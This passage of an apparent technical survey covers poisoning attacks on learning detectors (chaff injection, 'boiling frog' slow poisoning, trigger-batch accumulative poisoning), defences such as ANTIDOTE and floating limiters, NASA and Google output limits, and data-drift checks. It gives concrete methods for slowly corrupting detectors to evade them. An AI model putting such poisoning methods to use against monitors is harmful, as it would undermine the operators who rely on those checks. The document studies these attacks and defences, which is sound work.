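Normal operation did not trigger a false-alarm limit of 0.5%. This result is less reassuring than the others because the researchers drew their normal requests at random from a fixed pool, so honest traffic never drifted during the test. On a changing site, drift would also cause false alarms, and the operator would have to choose between a tight limit that often halts learning without an attack and a loose one that lets an attacker do more before learning halts. The analysis also leaves out attackers who send junk to set off alarms. If operators could not tell that junk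 from honest traffic, it might switch learning off.

Measuring a detector's false-alarm rate reliably requires a reasonable amount of traffic that the detector has not yet learned from. Kloft and Laskov suggest caching new data, perhaps for 24 hours, and training on it only once the false-alarm rate is known. With a 24-hour cache, the detector is always up to a day behind current traffic.

### Slow poisoning of a backbone detector

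Larger networks use detectors that retrain in batches, so attackers can plan around the retraining schedule. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, studied a detector designed to spot sudden floods of traffic, such as denial-of-service attacks, on a backbone network. They used about six months of data from 2004, in five-minute intervals, from Abilene, a network that linked American research institutions through 12 sites.

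Such a detector measures the total traffic on each link but not where that traffic comes from or goes. It relies on traffic on different links tending to rise and fall together, for instance over the course of a day. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique, finds the few combinations of links that account for most of the variation. On Abilene, four were enough. The detector treats variation along those four combinations as normal and raises an alarm when the remaining variation, called the residual, is large. The researchers assumed that operators retrain the detector every week on the previous week's traffic.

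PCA finds the directions in which traffic varies most, so an attacker can shift those directions by adding variation. Before the real attack, the attacker sends extra traffic, called chaff, in varying amounts along the route that the flood will later take. At the next retraining, the directions shift towards that route, and a flood along it then leaves only a small residual.

On clean data, the detector missed 3.67% of simulated floods. An attacker who could see only the traffic entering the network at one site raised this to 28% by adding chaff that increased average traffic on the affected links by 10%. A hypothetical attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, raised it to 38%. Giving the detector more than four directions did not help, a result already reported in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues,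 2008).

A 10% jump in one week might attract attention, so the researchers also tested a method they called boiling frog poisoning, after the folk tale of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating. The attacker adds a little chaff in the first week and more each week after that. The operator removes everything the current detector flags before training the next one, but the current detector has already learned to tolerate last week's chaff.

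When chaff raised traffic by 5% a week, the detector was missing half of all floods after three weeks. At 15% a week, it was missing more than 70% after three weeks, and at 2% a week, more than half after ten weeks. At the slower rates, the screening caught only about 5% of the chaff.

Raising traffic gradually kept any single week from looking very different from the one before, but it did not much reduce the total increase the attacker needed. To reach the same 50% in a single week, the attacker had to raise traffic by about 18%. Three weekly increases of 5% compound to about 16%, and ten of 2% to about 22%. As with spam filters, a comparison with data from months earlier would show the increase, but operators might mistake it for legitimate growth.

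The multi-week figures come from simulated traffic with regular daily and weekly cycles. The researchers could not use the real recordings for this test because the traffic changed so much that the PCA detector often performed badly from one week to the next, even without an attack. The simulated traffic was easier for the detector, so its failure there is good evidence that it is vulnerable to poisoning, but the exact percentages may not carry over to a real network. It is also unclear whether an attacker would bother to poison a detector that ordinary changes in traffic already disrupt.

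### ANTIDOTE

Rubinstein and colleagues built an alternative, ANTIDOTE, which retrains on the same schedule but measures variation differently. PCA uses variance, which squares each deviation from the average, so a few extreme readings can dominate it. ANTIDOTE uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the readings' distances from the median reading.

Five traffic readings of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 1.6 and a median absolute deviation of 1. If an attacker changes the last reading to 100, the standard deviation jumps to about 40, while the median absolute deviation stays at 1. An attacker would have to control half of the readings to push the median absolute deviation to an arbitrary value. Using this measure is another kind of update limit, which restricts how much an extreme reading can count without rejecting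 it.

ANTIDOTE looks for directions along which this sturdier measure is large, and it also uses medians to set its alarm threshold. On clean data it did almost as well as PCA. At any given level of chaff, it missed about half as many floods as PCA did. Once chaff raised traffic by 20%, the PCA detector did little better than guessing, while ANTIDOTE had lost only a little accuracy.

Slow poisoning was also less effective against ANTIDOTE. When the attacker increased the chaff by 1% or 2% a week, ANTIDOTE was still missing fewer than 20% of floods after ten weeks. At 5% and 15%, its miss rate rose for a few weeks and then fell, because the growing chaff became abnormal enough for the detector to reject it. With PCA, each week of poisoning made the next week's easier. ANTIDOTE stopped this cycle when the chaff grew quickly, but an attacker who added it more slowly still made gradual progress.

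There is reason to discount these results somewhat, because nobody in the study designed an attack specifically against ANTIDOTE, so its worst case remained unknown. The researchers had designed their strongest attack specifically against PCA, and it became the weakest of the three attacks against ANTIDOTE. The crudest attack, which added a fixed amount of chaff at random times, became relatively more effective, because when about half of the readings shift together, the median no longer shows clearly which half is normal.

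The weakness extends beyond traffic volumes. *The Frog-Boiling Attack* describes slow poisoning of network coordinate systems, in which computers estimate the delays between them by exchanging measurements. Attackers made up only 5% of the network, but their small, consistent lies got past a defence that rejected outliers. The median relative error of the estimates rose from 0.28 after two hours to 0.57 after 14. Random lies, which are easier to reject, did less damage.

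### Limits on direction as well as size

Most learning systems have no single centre to drag. They adjust many parameters by gradient descent, in which each example nudges the parameters in whichever direction would reduce the error on that example:

new parameters = old parameters − *η* × *g*

Here *g* is the gradient, which gives the direction and steepness of the error, and *η* is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) examines four common defences for systems that take one such step for each example as it arrives. The系统 studied is logistic regression, a simple classifier that weighs an example's features to choose between two categories. Each defence filters the examples before the classifier learns from them.

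One defence rejects any example whose feature vector is longer than a limit *R*. For logistic regression, the gradient is never longer than the example, so no step can be longer than *η* × *R*. This is the gradient version of the *r* / *n* limit, and it fails for the same reason. Small examples can point in any direction, so an attacker can always choose ones that push the classifier towards a chosen target. Wang and colleagues proved that such an attacker can bring the classifier as close as desired to any target, and that the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision required. When *R* is small, halving it roughly doubles that number, but it also excludes more legitimate examples and slows learning from the rest.

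Trusted labels can do better. The attacker may submit any example, but someone else labels it, as when an analyst decides whether a suspicious file is malicious. Whether this works depends on the directions in which correctly labelled examples can push the classifier. If all the possible pushes lie within a region that excludes the direction the attacker needs, no number of examples will reach the target. If even small pushes in that direction are possible, the attack is as quick as before. The Berkeley spam attacks, in which every label was correct, show that trusted labels may achieve little.

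The last two defences reject examples that lie too far from the average of their category. One of them, called the Slab defence, measures that distance only along the line joining the two categories' averages, where a misleading example does most to confuse the categories. Wang and colleagues concluded that Slab may be highly effective overall. However, they calculated the averages from clean data, and a system that updated them from live traffic would bring back the problem of the moving centre.

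The proofs concern a very strong attacker who knows all the honest data in advance, can insert examples anywhere and cares only about the final model. The researchers also tested a more realistic attacker who sees only past data, can act only at fixed moments and wants to cause errors throughout. The defences worked well against this attacker when the two categories were far apart and examples had few features. When examples had many features and the categories nearly touched, even this weaker attacker did serious damage. Intrusion detection is probably closer to these harder conditions, because the web requests in Kloft and Laskov's tests had more than 16 million possible three-byte sequences and some attacks lay just outside the boundary of normal traffic.

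### Damage that waits for a trigger

Neural networks learn by the same kind of step, but the effect of a step of a given length can vary greatly with the model's current parameters. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that exploits this. The attacker first supplies poisoned data that leaves the model's accuracy unchanged but shifts its parameters so that it becomes unusually sensitive to one further update. The attacker then supplies a trigger batch, and a single training step on it causes accuracy to collapse. The paper demonstrates the attack on image classifiers, in simulations of models that keep learning from incoming data.

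Boiling frog poisoning makes the detector steadily worse, so an operator with clean test data could notice the decline. Accumulative poisoning causes no visible decline until the last step, the trigger, so every candidate model before then passes a check against a reference set. Limiting how far the parameters may move in one step also offers less protection than it seems to, because the attacker has already prepared the model so that a small step is enough to cause the damage.

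A staging buffer still helps. If the operator tests the model after each batch and before promotion, the collapse happens in the candidate and users never see it. Recovery is harder, because discarding the trigger batch and rolling back to the last checkpoint that passed its tests is not enough. That checkpoint already contains the effects of the first phase, so another trigger batch could make it collapse again. The operator would have to return to a checkpoint from before the poisoning began, and the accuracy record does not show when that was.

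## Output limits on a learning flight controller and a data-centre cooling system

Engineers who let learning software run machinery often rely on output limits instead of the update limits used in intrusion detectors. NASA used one in 2006 on a fighter aircraft whose neural network learned in flight, and Google has put several on a system that cools its data centres. Both organisations were guarding mainly against faults and bad learning, not attackers.

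### A network that learned to correct for damage

Pilots have sometimes landed severely damaged aircraft, but usually only with great skill and luck. NASA wanted a controller that would reduce the need for both. Its test aircraft, the NF-15B, was a heavily modified F-15 with small extra wings, called canards, in front of the main wings. Software moved all the control surfaces, with no mechanical link to the pilot's stick.

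*Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes how the controller worked. When the pilot moved the stick, the software calculated how a healthy aircraft should respond. It used a simplified model of the aircraft to work out which control surface movements would produce that response, and a conventional feedback loop corrected the remaining errors. If a surface jammed, the simplified model no longer matched the aircraft and the errors grew. Three small neural networks, one each for pitch, roll and yaw, learned from those errors and added further corrections.

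Each network multiplied its inputs by learned weights and added up the results. The pitch network had seven inputs, including the pitch command, the pitch error and the angle at which the wings met the air. The software updated the weights 80 times a second with this rule:

rate of change of *W* = −*G* × (*Z* × *B* + *L* × |*Z*| × *W*)

Here *W* is a weight, *B* is the input it multiplies, and *Z* is the learning signal, which measures how far the aircraft's response is from the intended one. *G* sets how fast the network learns. The first term, *Z* × *B*, changes a weight most when both the error and the weight's input are large. By itself, this term would let a weight grow for as long as an error lasted, even if no control surface could correct the error.

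The second term, *L* × |*Z*| × *W*, limits that growth by pulling each weight back towards zero, pulling larger weights more strongly. If *Z* and *B* stay constant, the two terms cancel once the weight reaches a size of |*B*| / *L*. With an input of 2 and *L* set to 0.5, for example, the weight can't grow beyond 4. A larger error makes the weight reach that limit sooner but doesn't raise the limit. When the error is zero, both terms are zero and the network keeps what it has learned.

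Engineers also capped the weights directly and added dead zones, which are ranges of small errors that the network did not adjust to.

A mathematical proof guaranteed that the weights and errors would stay bounded, but it covered only the equations, not a programming mistake or a broken processor. The networks ran on a single research computer with no backup, so one fault could have produced almost any command. The main flight computers, which had four redundant channels, could therefore disconnect the networks and fly the aircraft using only conventional control laws, which are fixed rules that do not learn.

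### Why a fixed envelope acted too late

NASA worried most about a hardover, in which a network suddenly commands a large movement of a control surface and holds it. The pilots required that disconnecting the networks never add more than 2 g of vertical acceleration, or 0.5 g sideways, to steady flight. Level flight is already 1 g, so the vertical limit was 3 g in total.

NASA's first safeguard was a fixed envelope, a list of permitted ranges for acceleration, roll rate, altitude and other measurements. If any measurement left its range, the flight computers disconnected the networks. In a simulated pitch hardover, they did so at 6 g, as designed, but the aircraft was already pitching up so fast that its momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a simulated roll hardover, the sideways acceleration was unacceptable but stayed below the envelope's limit, so the networks remained connected.

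Lowering the limit enough to keep the peak under 3 g would have ruled out the 4 g turns in the test programme. The underlying fault was that the envelope limited the aircraft's motion, which responds to a command only after a delay. A limit on the command can act before the aircraft moves.

### The floating limiter

An aircraft with a jammed tail surface may need a large, lasting correction just to fly level. A fixed cap on the command, if low enough to make a hardover harmless, could also rule out that correction. To avoid this problem, researchers at West Virginia University worked on a floating limiter for NASA. It allows commands that are fast but small or large but slow, and stops those that are large, fast and sustained. *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations* (Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues, 2004) describes the limiter in detail.

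1. When the pilot engages a network, the flight computers place an upper and a lower limit around its current command. Inside this window, the command can change as fast as the control surfaces can move.
2. The window follows the command, but no faster than a set drift rate.
3. If the command reaches the edge of the window, the flight computers hold it there. From then on it can move further in that direction only as fast as the window drifts.
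4. At the same moment, the flight computers signal the network to stop learning, and they start a timer.
5. If the command comes back inside the window before the time runs out, the timer resets. Otherwise, the flight computers disconnect the networks and revert to the conventional laws.

In the 2004 design, the upper edge at each step is

the smaller of (command + *Δ*) and (previous upper edge + *R* × elapsed time)

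where *Δ* is the distance from the command to the edge when the window is centred, and *R* is the drift rate. The lower edge works the same way in reverse.

With NASA's pitch settings, the limiter blocks most of a hardover. The networks commanded angular accelerations, measured in degrees per second squared. *Δ* was 52, the timer ran for a tenth of a second, and the drift rate for one kind of damage was 90 per second. If a faulty network's command jumps from 0 to 250, the limiter passes 52 at once and lets the command rise by another 9 before the timer runs out, so the aircraft never receives more than about 61.

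With the same settings, the limiter would not stop a command that rises by 80 per second, because the window keeps up with it. The command would reach 300 in under four seconds. An attacker can shift an intrusion detector's moving boundary in much the same way. To stop such a rise, NASA added fixed outer limits, at 300 in either direction for pitch, and any command beyond them disconnected the networks.

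Stopping the learning matters because the limiter itself creates errors. When it holds a command back, the aircraft responds less than it would have to the full command, so the error persists. If the network kept learning, the update rule would keep increasing its weights to correct an error they could no longer affect, and the command would be further off when the limiter released it.

With the floating limiter, the simulated hardovers peaked at about 2.3 g. Larson and colleagues also simulated hardovers on an already damaged aircraft. They calculated the load on the forward fuselage as a percentage of the design limit load, the greatest load the structure is designed to carry in service.

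| Simulated damage | Floating limiter | Peak vertical acceleration | Peak sideways acceleration | Load on forward fuselage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canards moving the wrong way | On | 2.5 g | under 0.25 g | well below 80% |
| Canards moving the wrong way | Off | 11 g | 2.5 g | over 200% |
| Left tail surface jammed | On | 2.5 g | under 0.25 g | well below 80% |
| Left tail surface jammed | Off | 8.5 g | 1.75 g | over 150% |

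### Tuning, testing and needless disengagements

The team tuned the limiter in a simulator until it met the pilots' acceleration limits and kept loads below 80% of the design limit. No single setting worked throughout a flight. The window had to drift very slowly while the aircraft was undamaged, faster for the first three seconds after damage, and at another rate once the aircraft had settled. For the jammed tail surface, the window's drift rates in pitch were 1, 50 and 90, in that order. Engineers also set different rates for different kinds and sizes of damage.

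They could do this because they chose the damage and knew when it would begin. On an aircraft hit by debris, software would have to either detect and identify the damage first or use one compromise setting for all cases. The published results don't show how well the limiter would work under those conditions.

To test the settings, engineers simulated rolls, tight turns and sudden reversals. They inserted one hardover per run, at half-second intervals through the manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. If any run exceeded 80% of the design limit load, NASA did not fly that condition. It made an exception only if further analysis showed that the scripted stick movements were partly responsible and a rerun with a pilot's recorded movements stayed within the limit.

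In a few simulations of the most severe damage, when an aircraft would most need the correction, the limiter disconnected the networks during a manoeuvre or moments after they were engaged. Larson and colleagues described it as "too efficient". Replacing the scripted inputs with recorded pilot inputs solved the problem, because a human pilot compensated for the damage in a way the script did not.

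The flights gave a better result. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that there were no needless disengagements during normal flying and a few when pilots flew aggressively. Pilots also had to pull the stick back no faster than the window could drift.

### What the networks did in flight

A limiter cannot make a network learn the right thing, and the flights gave mixed results on whether the network did. In early 2006, two test pilots flew in formation with another aircraft while software simulated damage by holding the left tail surface still, either at its normal position or two or four degrees away from it. They rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10, with ratings below 4 counting as good. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS)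 Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) gives their ratings for holding a precise position. With no simulated damage, both pilots gave a 2.

| Position of jammed surface | Pilot A, networks off | Pilot A, networks on | Pilot B, networks off | Pilot B, networks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 for pitch, 7 for roll |
| 2 degrees off | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 for pitch, 7 for roll |
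| 4 degrees off | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 for pitch, 4 for roll |

The networks generally made the aircraft respond better in pitch, but in two tests pilot B's corrections started a side-to-side rocking. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced this to a weight that fed roll commands into the pitch correction. Another weight, in the roll network, could have corrected the problem, but it hardly changed because the roll errors all fell inside its dead zone, a range of small errors ignored to prevent pointless learning. One of the pitch weights also reached its cap, which may have kept the pitch response from improving further.

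Only two pilots gave the ratings, and they were learning too. Pilot A's rating for the same damage improved from 5 to 3 between two flights without the networks, which left less for the networks to improve.

The clearest benefit came from a different test, in which engineers reversed the movement of the canards to make the aircraft less stable. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports the effect on phase margin, which is the extra lag a control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. The networks raised it from 17 degrees to 46 at the most severe setting flown with them on.

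But when the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre, the weights changed again instead of settling, and one reached its cap. The aircraft then followed the intended response more closely but had less margin against fast oscillations, and further learning in that direction could eventually have made the structure vibrate. The networks learned only from tracking errors, which did not measure that margin.

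Bomben and colleagues concluded that the system had needed so much tuning that this "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure".

### Google's cooling controller

A data centre's cooling plant reacts much more slowly than a fighter aircraft, which leaves time to check each command before carrying it out. Google (2016) reported that machine learning from its subsidiary DeepMind had cut the energy it used for cooling by 40%. At that stage the system only recommended actions, and operators decided whether to take them. The operators found this too much work and asked whether the system could act on its own. Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*, announced that it was doing so in several data centres.

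Every five minutes, software in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the software discards any combination whose predicted effect is too uncertain. It checks the best of the rest against safety constraints that the operators wrote. The chosen settings then go to the data centre, where the local control system checks them against its own constraints before applying them. As on the NASA aircraft, the last check runs on separate equipment, so a fault in the cloud software cannot remove it.

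Operators can switch off the controller at any time, and the plant then returns to the rules that ran it before. Google also restricted the controller to a narrower range of settings than the plant could use, and accepted that this might reduce the energy savings.

Over nine months, the reported energy saving rose from 12% to about 30%. Google attributed the improvement to the growing amount of data, but the evidence for this is fairly weak because the saving was measured against the plant's past performance. The measure, energy used per unit of cooling, adjusts for changes in demand but not for the weather, and one operator praised the system for exploiting winter conditions.

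### Trials in other buildings

Later trials gave a fairer comparison. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar controller that DeepMind and Google tested with Trane, a maker of building-management systems. One site was a university and the other combined shops, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the new controller and Trane's conventional one ran on alternate days. The new controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Trane had tuned its own controller beforehand, so the saving against a typical plant might be larger.

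The controller retrained every day on all the data it had collected, so its predictions kept changing while its limits stayed in place. These limits were of two kinds. The 59 limits on actions covered the settings themselves, and software could enforce them exactly by never considering a setting outside them. Another 24 limits covered measurements such as water temperature, which depend on what the plant does next. For these, the controller had to rely on a prediction and allowed an action only if

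*μ* + *α* × *σ* ≤ *u*

The controller rejects an action if *μ* + *ασ* exceeds *u*, where *μ* is the average prediction of several neural networks, *σ* is how much their predictions differ, *α* sets the level of caution, and *u* is the limit. Suppose water must stay at or below 10 degrees and the networks predict 9 on average, with a *σ* of 0.6. If *α* is 2, the sum is 9 + 2 × 0.6 = 10.2, so the controller rejects the action.

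This kind of limit holds only if the prediction is right. The controller broke these limits about as often as Trane's controller did.

Writing the limits down was hard. Building managers could easily say whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every unacceptable one in mathematical form. Some limits conflicted, and at times no action open to the controller satisfied them all. At other times, the engineers saw Trane's controller take a sensible action that the engineers' limits forbade. The engineers spent a long time relaxing the limits with Trane and the managers.

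The limits also could not reveal that a model was useless for choosing settings. Trane's controller had always reacted to the same conditions in the same way, so a model trained on its records could predict energy use accurately from the conditions alone and ignore the settings. The engineers wrote tests based on a few dozen known relationships, such as the extra energy wasted by running too many chillers when demand is low. A combined score on these tests became the main factor in deciding whether to promote a new model, so the tests served as a reference set.

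Other companies have since tried the approach. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024), the Canadian telecoms company TELUS and the Vector Institute built a system that trains in a simulated copy of a building, where mistakes do no harm. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the Trane trials as two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a reward). That doubt is less persuasive because Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, describe their own reinforcement-learning method as similar to the one in Google's data centres.

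### The general form

All these output limits have the same basic form. If the learning component proposes an output *u*, and *A* is the set of outputs that the rules allow at that moment, the system carries out

*a* = the member of *A* closest to *u*

Mathematicians call this projecting *u* onto *A*. Projection leaves *u* unchanged if it is already allowed. For a single number with a lower and an upper limit, projection replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit, as the floating limiter does at the edge of its window. Google's controller instead searches only among allowed settings. Both methods keep the output in *A*, whatever the system has learned.

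That guarantee depends on someone being able to define *A* in terms of outputs, but people usually care about consequences. NASA wanted to limit the loads on the aircraft's structure. Its engineers first tried to use an onboard model that predicted 45 loads at 20 points, but it needed more memory than the flight computer had. They limited the networks' commands instead, and relied on simulation to show that allowed commands produced tolerable loads. They later found that the load model had needed repeated corrections during the flights and would not have been reliable enough anyway.

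The system also needs a safe fallback for when *A* is empty or the learning component has failed. The cooling plants had one, because their old rules had run them for years. NASA's fallback was less realistic. In the 2004 design, switching back to the conventional control laws also removed the simulated damage, so those laws took over an undamaged aircraft. In a real failure, they would have to control an aircraft with the damage that the networks were meant to handle.

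### Free text

Software can enforce some limits on a chatbot exactly, such as restricting answers to a fixed menu, requiring a certain format or blocking a list of words. But blocking words doesn't block the ideas they express, and nobody can list every false or dangerous sentence. The same words may also be safe in one conversation and not in another. "Yes, that's fine" is a good answer to someone asking whether to take a painkiller with food, but a dangerous one if they asked about taking it with a bottle of whisky.

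An operator can train a second model to judge whether each answer is acceptable. Like the predicted limits in the cooling trials, this check works only as well as the model that performs it. If the second model also learns from users, they may be able to mislead both models.

Projection also fails, because sentences with similar wording can have very different meanings. "Take two tablets" and "take ten tablets" differ by one word. Software therefore can't safely replace an unacceptable answer with the nearest acceptable one, as it could with a temperature. It has to reject the answer and either generate another, which also needs checking, or use a fallback.

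A fallback for text is easy to provide. The chatbot can refuse, give a prewritten answer, as Tay did on certain topics, or pass the conversation to a person. A refusal is harmless when someone wants a rude joke, but it could be dangerous when someone asks what to do after taking an overdose. A prepared message with an emergency number would be much safer, provided the software recognises the situation. An earlier version of the model is a weaker fallback than NASA's conventional control laws, because it learned in the same way and may have the same faults.

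Output limits work better when text leads to an action. A shop could let its chatbot learn any way of talking to customers and use separate payment software to block any single refund above £50, though the chatbot could still promise a customer £500.

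## Statistical checks on the data that feeds Google's production models

Google checks each new batch of data before training a model on it. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes the software that does this inside the company's machine-learning platform. At the time, hundreds of product teams used it to check several petabytes (several million gigabytes) of data a day. Engineers designed it mainly to catch faults in other software, not attacks.

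### How a bug becomes training data

Suppose a video site's recommender receives a set of features with each request, such as the viewer's device and the number of videos the viewer watched last week. An engineer tidies the code that looks up that number and introduces a bug. For some viewers, the lookup fails and returns an error code, −1. A conventional program might crash, but a model treats −1 as just another number, so the service stays up and gives those viewers worse recommendations.

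That night, the site matches the day's requests with the clicks that followed and trains a new model on them. The training code accepts −1 too. The held-out test data comes from the same logs and contains the same fault, so the new model passes its tests. This repeats every night until someone notices the fault.

Fixing the bug can then reduce accuracy a second time. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Facebook app release in which the sound doesn't work. Models retrain on the faulty audio features, so when engineers restore the sound, the models make mistakes on correct data. Engineers at Meta, Facebook's parent company, often take longer to find and fix a bug than the few hours between retrainings.

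### A schema that people approve

Google's first check compares each batch with a schema, which is a list of the features that engineers expect and the rules each one should follow. The rules cover a feature's type, how often it must be present, how many values it may have in one example and which values are allowed. The video site's schema might include these entries:

| Feature | Type | Must be present in | Allowed values |
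|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Text | Every example | Phone, computer, television |
| Videos watched last week | Whole number | At least 99% of examples | 0 or more |
| Clicked | Yes or no | Training data only | Yes, no |

The second rule would catch the −1 on the first day. The last entry allows live requests to differ legitimately from training data, since nobody knows whether a viewer will click until after the model has answered.

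Writing such rules by hand for thousands of features would take too long, so the software drafts a schema from an early batch. Engineers then correct the draft and keep it under version control alongside their code. When a later batch breaks a rule, the alert identifies the feature and includes a schema change that would make the batch valid. An engineer has to decide whether to accept the change or fix the data. For example, the engineer should accept the change if the value "headset" appears because the site has launched an app for headsets, but fix the data if "TV" appears because someone renamed "television" in one program.

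Human approval matters because software that updated its own schema would accept −1 as normal after the first bad night. But approval helps only if the engineer examines the proposed change carefully, and accepting it is usually the quickest way to clear an alert.

A schema can also help find faults in the training code. Google's software generates random examples that match the schema and runs the training code on them. If the code takes the logarithm of a count, for instance, and the schema allows a count of zero, the test fails before a zero appears in real data. Zinkevich and colleagues report that 6% of these test runs found an error in the code's assumptions or a gap in the schema.

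A schema can't catch a wrong value that obeys the rules. If the failed lookup had returned 0 instead of −1, every example would have passed.

### Comparing training data with serving data

A model can also fail because its training data differs from its serving data, which is the data it receives in live requests. This often happens when separate programs compute features for training and serving, and someone changes only one. Timing can cause the same problem. If the training program looks up a video's total views at midnight, it may record 5,000 for a request that the live model answered at noon, when the total was 2,000.

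Google's software detects such differences by matching each training example with the live request it came from and comparing them feature by feature. It also compares the distribution of each feature in the training and live data, which can reveal a training program that samples the wrong requests even though every value is correct.

The Google Play app store provided the clearest evidence that this comparison is worthwhile. Its engineers found that a few features were always present in the training data but always missing from the serving logs, so the model had learned to rely on information it never received in use. Removing the difference increased installations from the store's main page by 2% in an A/B test.

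Advertising engineers Cheng, Wang and colleagues at Pinterest recently traced a similar fault. Their new models for predicting which ads would lead to purchases or other actions kept doing better on logged data without improving results for advertisers. According to the summary site sysdesign-wiki, the error on logged data fell by 20% to 45%, while the cost per action stayed the same or rose slightly.

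The Pinterest team first ruled out mistakes in the offline tests, slow responses and too small a share of traffic for the new model. They then compared the training tables with a dashboard of the features available in live use. Several important groups of features had never reached the system that prepared ads for the model. After engineers added them, the live error began to fall. They also changed the default in their configuration tool so that a feature added to the later ranking stage is automatically considered for this earlier stage.

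They found another mismatch specific to models built in two halves. One half turned the user's request into a list of numbers, the other did the same for each ad, and the system scored how well the two lists matched. Because the lists for ads took time to rebuild, a request processed by today's version of the model could be matched with ads processed by yesterday's. Each half worked correctly, so checking either one alone would not have revealed the problem. For large groups of ads, the team now prefers to rebuild all the lists with a single version.

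The food-delivery company DoorDash reports reducing a similar gap between offline and live results from 4.3% to 0.76%. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one.

### Measuring how far a batch has moved

To catch wrong values that obey the schema, Google's software also compares each batch with earlier ones. For a feature with a fixed set of values, it calculates each value's share of the old batch, *p*, and of the new batch, *q*, and takes the largest difference:

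*d* = the largest of |*p* − *q*| over all values

Suppose yesterday 50% of the video site's requests came from phones, 30% from computers and 20% from televisions. Today the shares are 38%, 30% and 32%. The differences are 0.12, 0 and 0.12, so *d* is 0.12. If the team has set a limit of 0.05, it receives an alert listing the values that changed most.

A statistician might instead use a significance test, which measures how likely a difference at least this large would be if both batches came from the same source. With enough data, that probability is nearly always tiny. If two batches contain ten million rows each and the share of phones rises from 50.0% to 50.1%, chance alone would produce so large a difference less than once in 100,000 tries. The test would flag this change, even though it almost certainly doesn't matter to the model. Real data changes by this much every day. The distance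 between the two batches is only 0.001, well below any sensible limit.

Zinkevich and colleagues also preferred this distance because a team can decide that no value's share should change by more than five percentage points without knowing any statistics. Few engineers could say what limit to set on more abstract measures, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses the difference between two distributions as a quantity of information.

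The measure can miss important changes and raise false alarms. If a value makes up 0.5% of requests and disappears, *d* is only 0.005, although those requests may all come from one country or one group of users. The measure also understates changes in features with many values. If 1,000 song titles each account for 0.1% of plays and 1,000 different titles replace them all, *d* is 0.001. In a batch of only 100 rows, a value whose true share is 50% will typically come out about five points too high or too low, so a limit of 0.05 would produce frequent false alarms.

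Comparing only with the previous batch also lets slow changes through, including the slow poisoning that defeated the intrusion detectors.

### What the checks found at Google

Zinkevich and colleagues examined more than 700 of Google's pipelines, the chains of programs that prepare data and train models. Over 30 days, 10% of the pipelines received a feature that was not in the schema, 6% received an unexpected value for a feature with a fixed list of allowed values, and 6% were missing an expected feature. The researchers counted a fault as fixed if the alert had stopped two days later without any change to the schema. By that measure, teams fixed 65% of the unexpected features, 66% of the unexpected values and 53% of the missing features.

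Those figures suggest that most alerts pointed to faults worth repairing. They are approximate, because an alert can also stop when a temporary fault goes away by itself. They also exclude faults that triggered no alert.

Some teams used the checks for other purposes. While moving a video recommender to Google's newer platform, one team used the alerts to find faults in its data that were making the model worse. Two other teams checked that features were intact after a move to a new storage system, and some ran the software without training any model.

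### Other measures of drift

Engineers outside Google use several other measures, each with its own blind spot.

| Measure | What it calculates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Population stability index (PSI) | The sum of (*q* − *p*) × ln(*q* / *p*) over values or ranges of values | Gives false alarms on small batches |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test | The largest gap between two cumulative curves, which show what share of the data lies below each value | Flags trivial gaps in large batches |
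| Wasserstein distance | The total area between those two curves | Depends on the feature's units, so each feature needs its own limit |
| Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) | The difference between two batches across all features at once | Can miss a change in a single feature |
| Adversarial validation | How well a classifier can tell old examples from new ones | Can miss small changes |

The first three checks cover one feature at a time, so they miss changes in how features combine. If half of all requests come from phones and half arrive in the evening, both shares could stay the same while phone requests shifted entirely from mornings to evenings.

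The choice of measure can affect whether a team gets an alert. In the video site's example, the PSI is −0.12 × ln(0.38 / 0.50) + 0.12 × ln(0.32 / 0.20), or about 0.09. The usual limit for PSI is 0.2, so a team using it would get no alert for this change, even though the change exceeded the limit on *d*.

### False alarms

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, tested how often such measures raise an alarm when nothing has changed. He drew 30 daily batches at random from a single set of census records with 14 features, so any alarm had to be false. PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 29 days with 100, on about 12 with 150 and on fewer than two with 200. With 300 or more records a day, there were no false alarms.

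Most of this follows from the PSI formula. When a small batch and a large reference set come from the same source, PSI still averages about (*k* − 1) / *n*, where *k* is the number of ranges and *n* is the batch size. Singh used ten ranges, so with 50 records the average is 9 / 50, or 0.18. This is just under the limit of 0.2, so random variation pushes some features over it.

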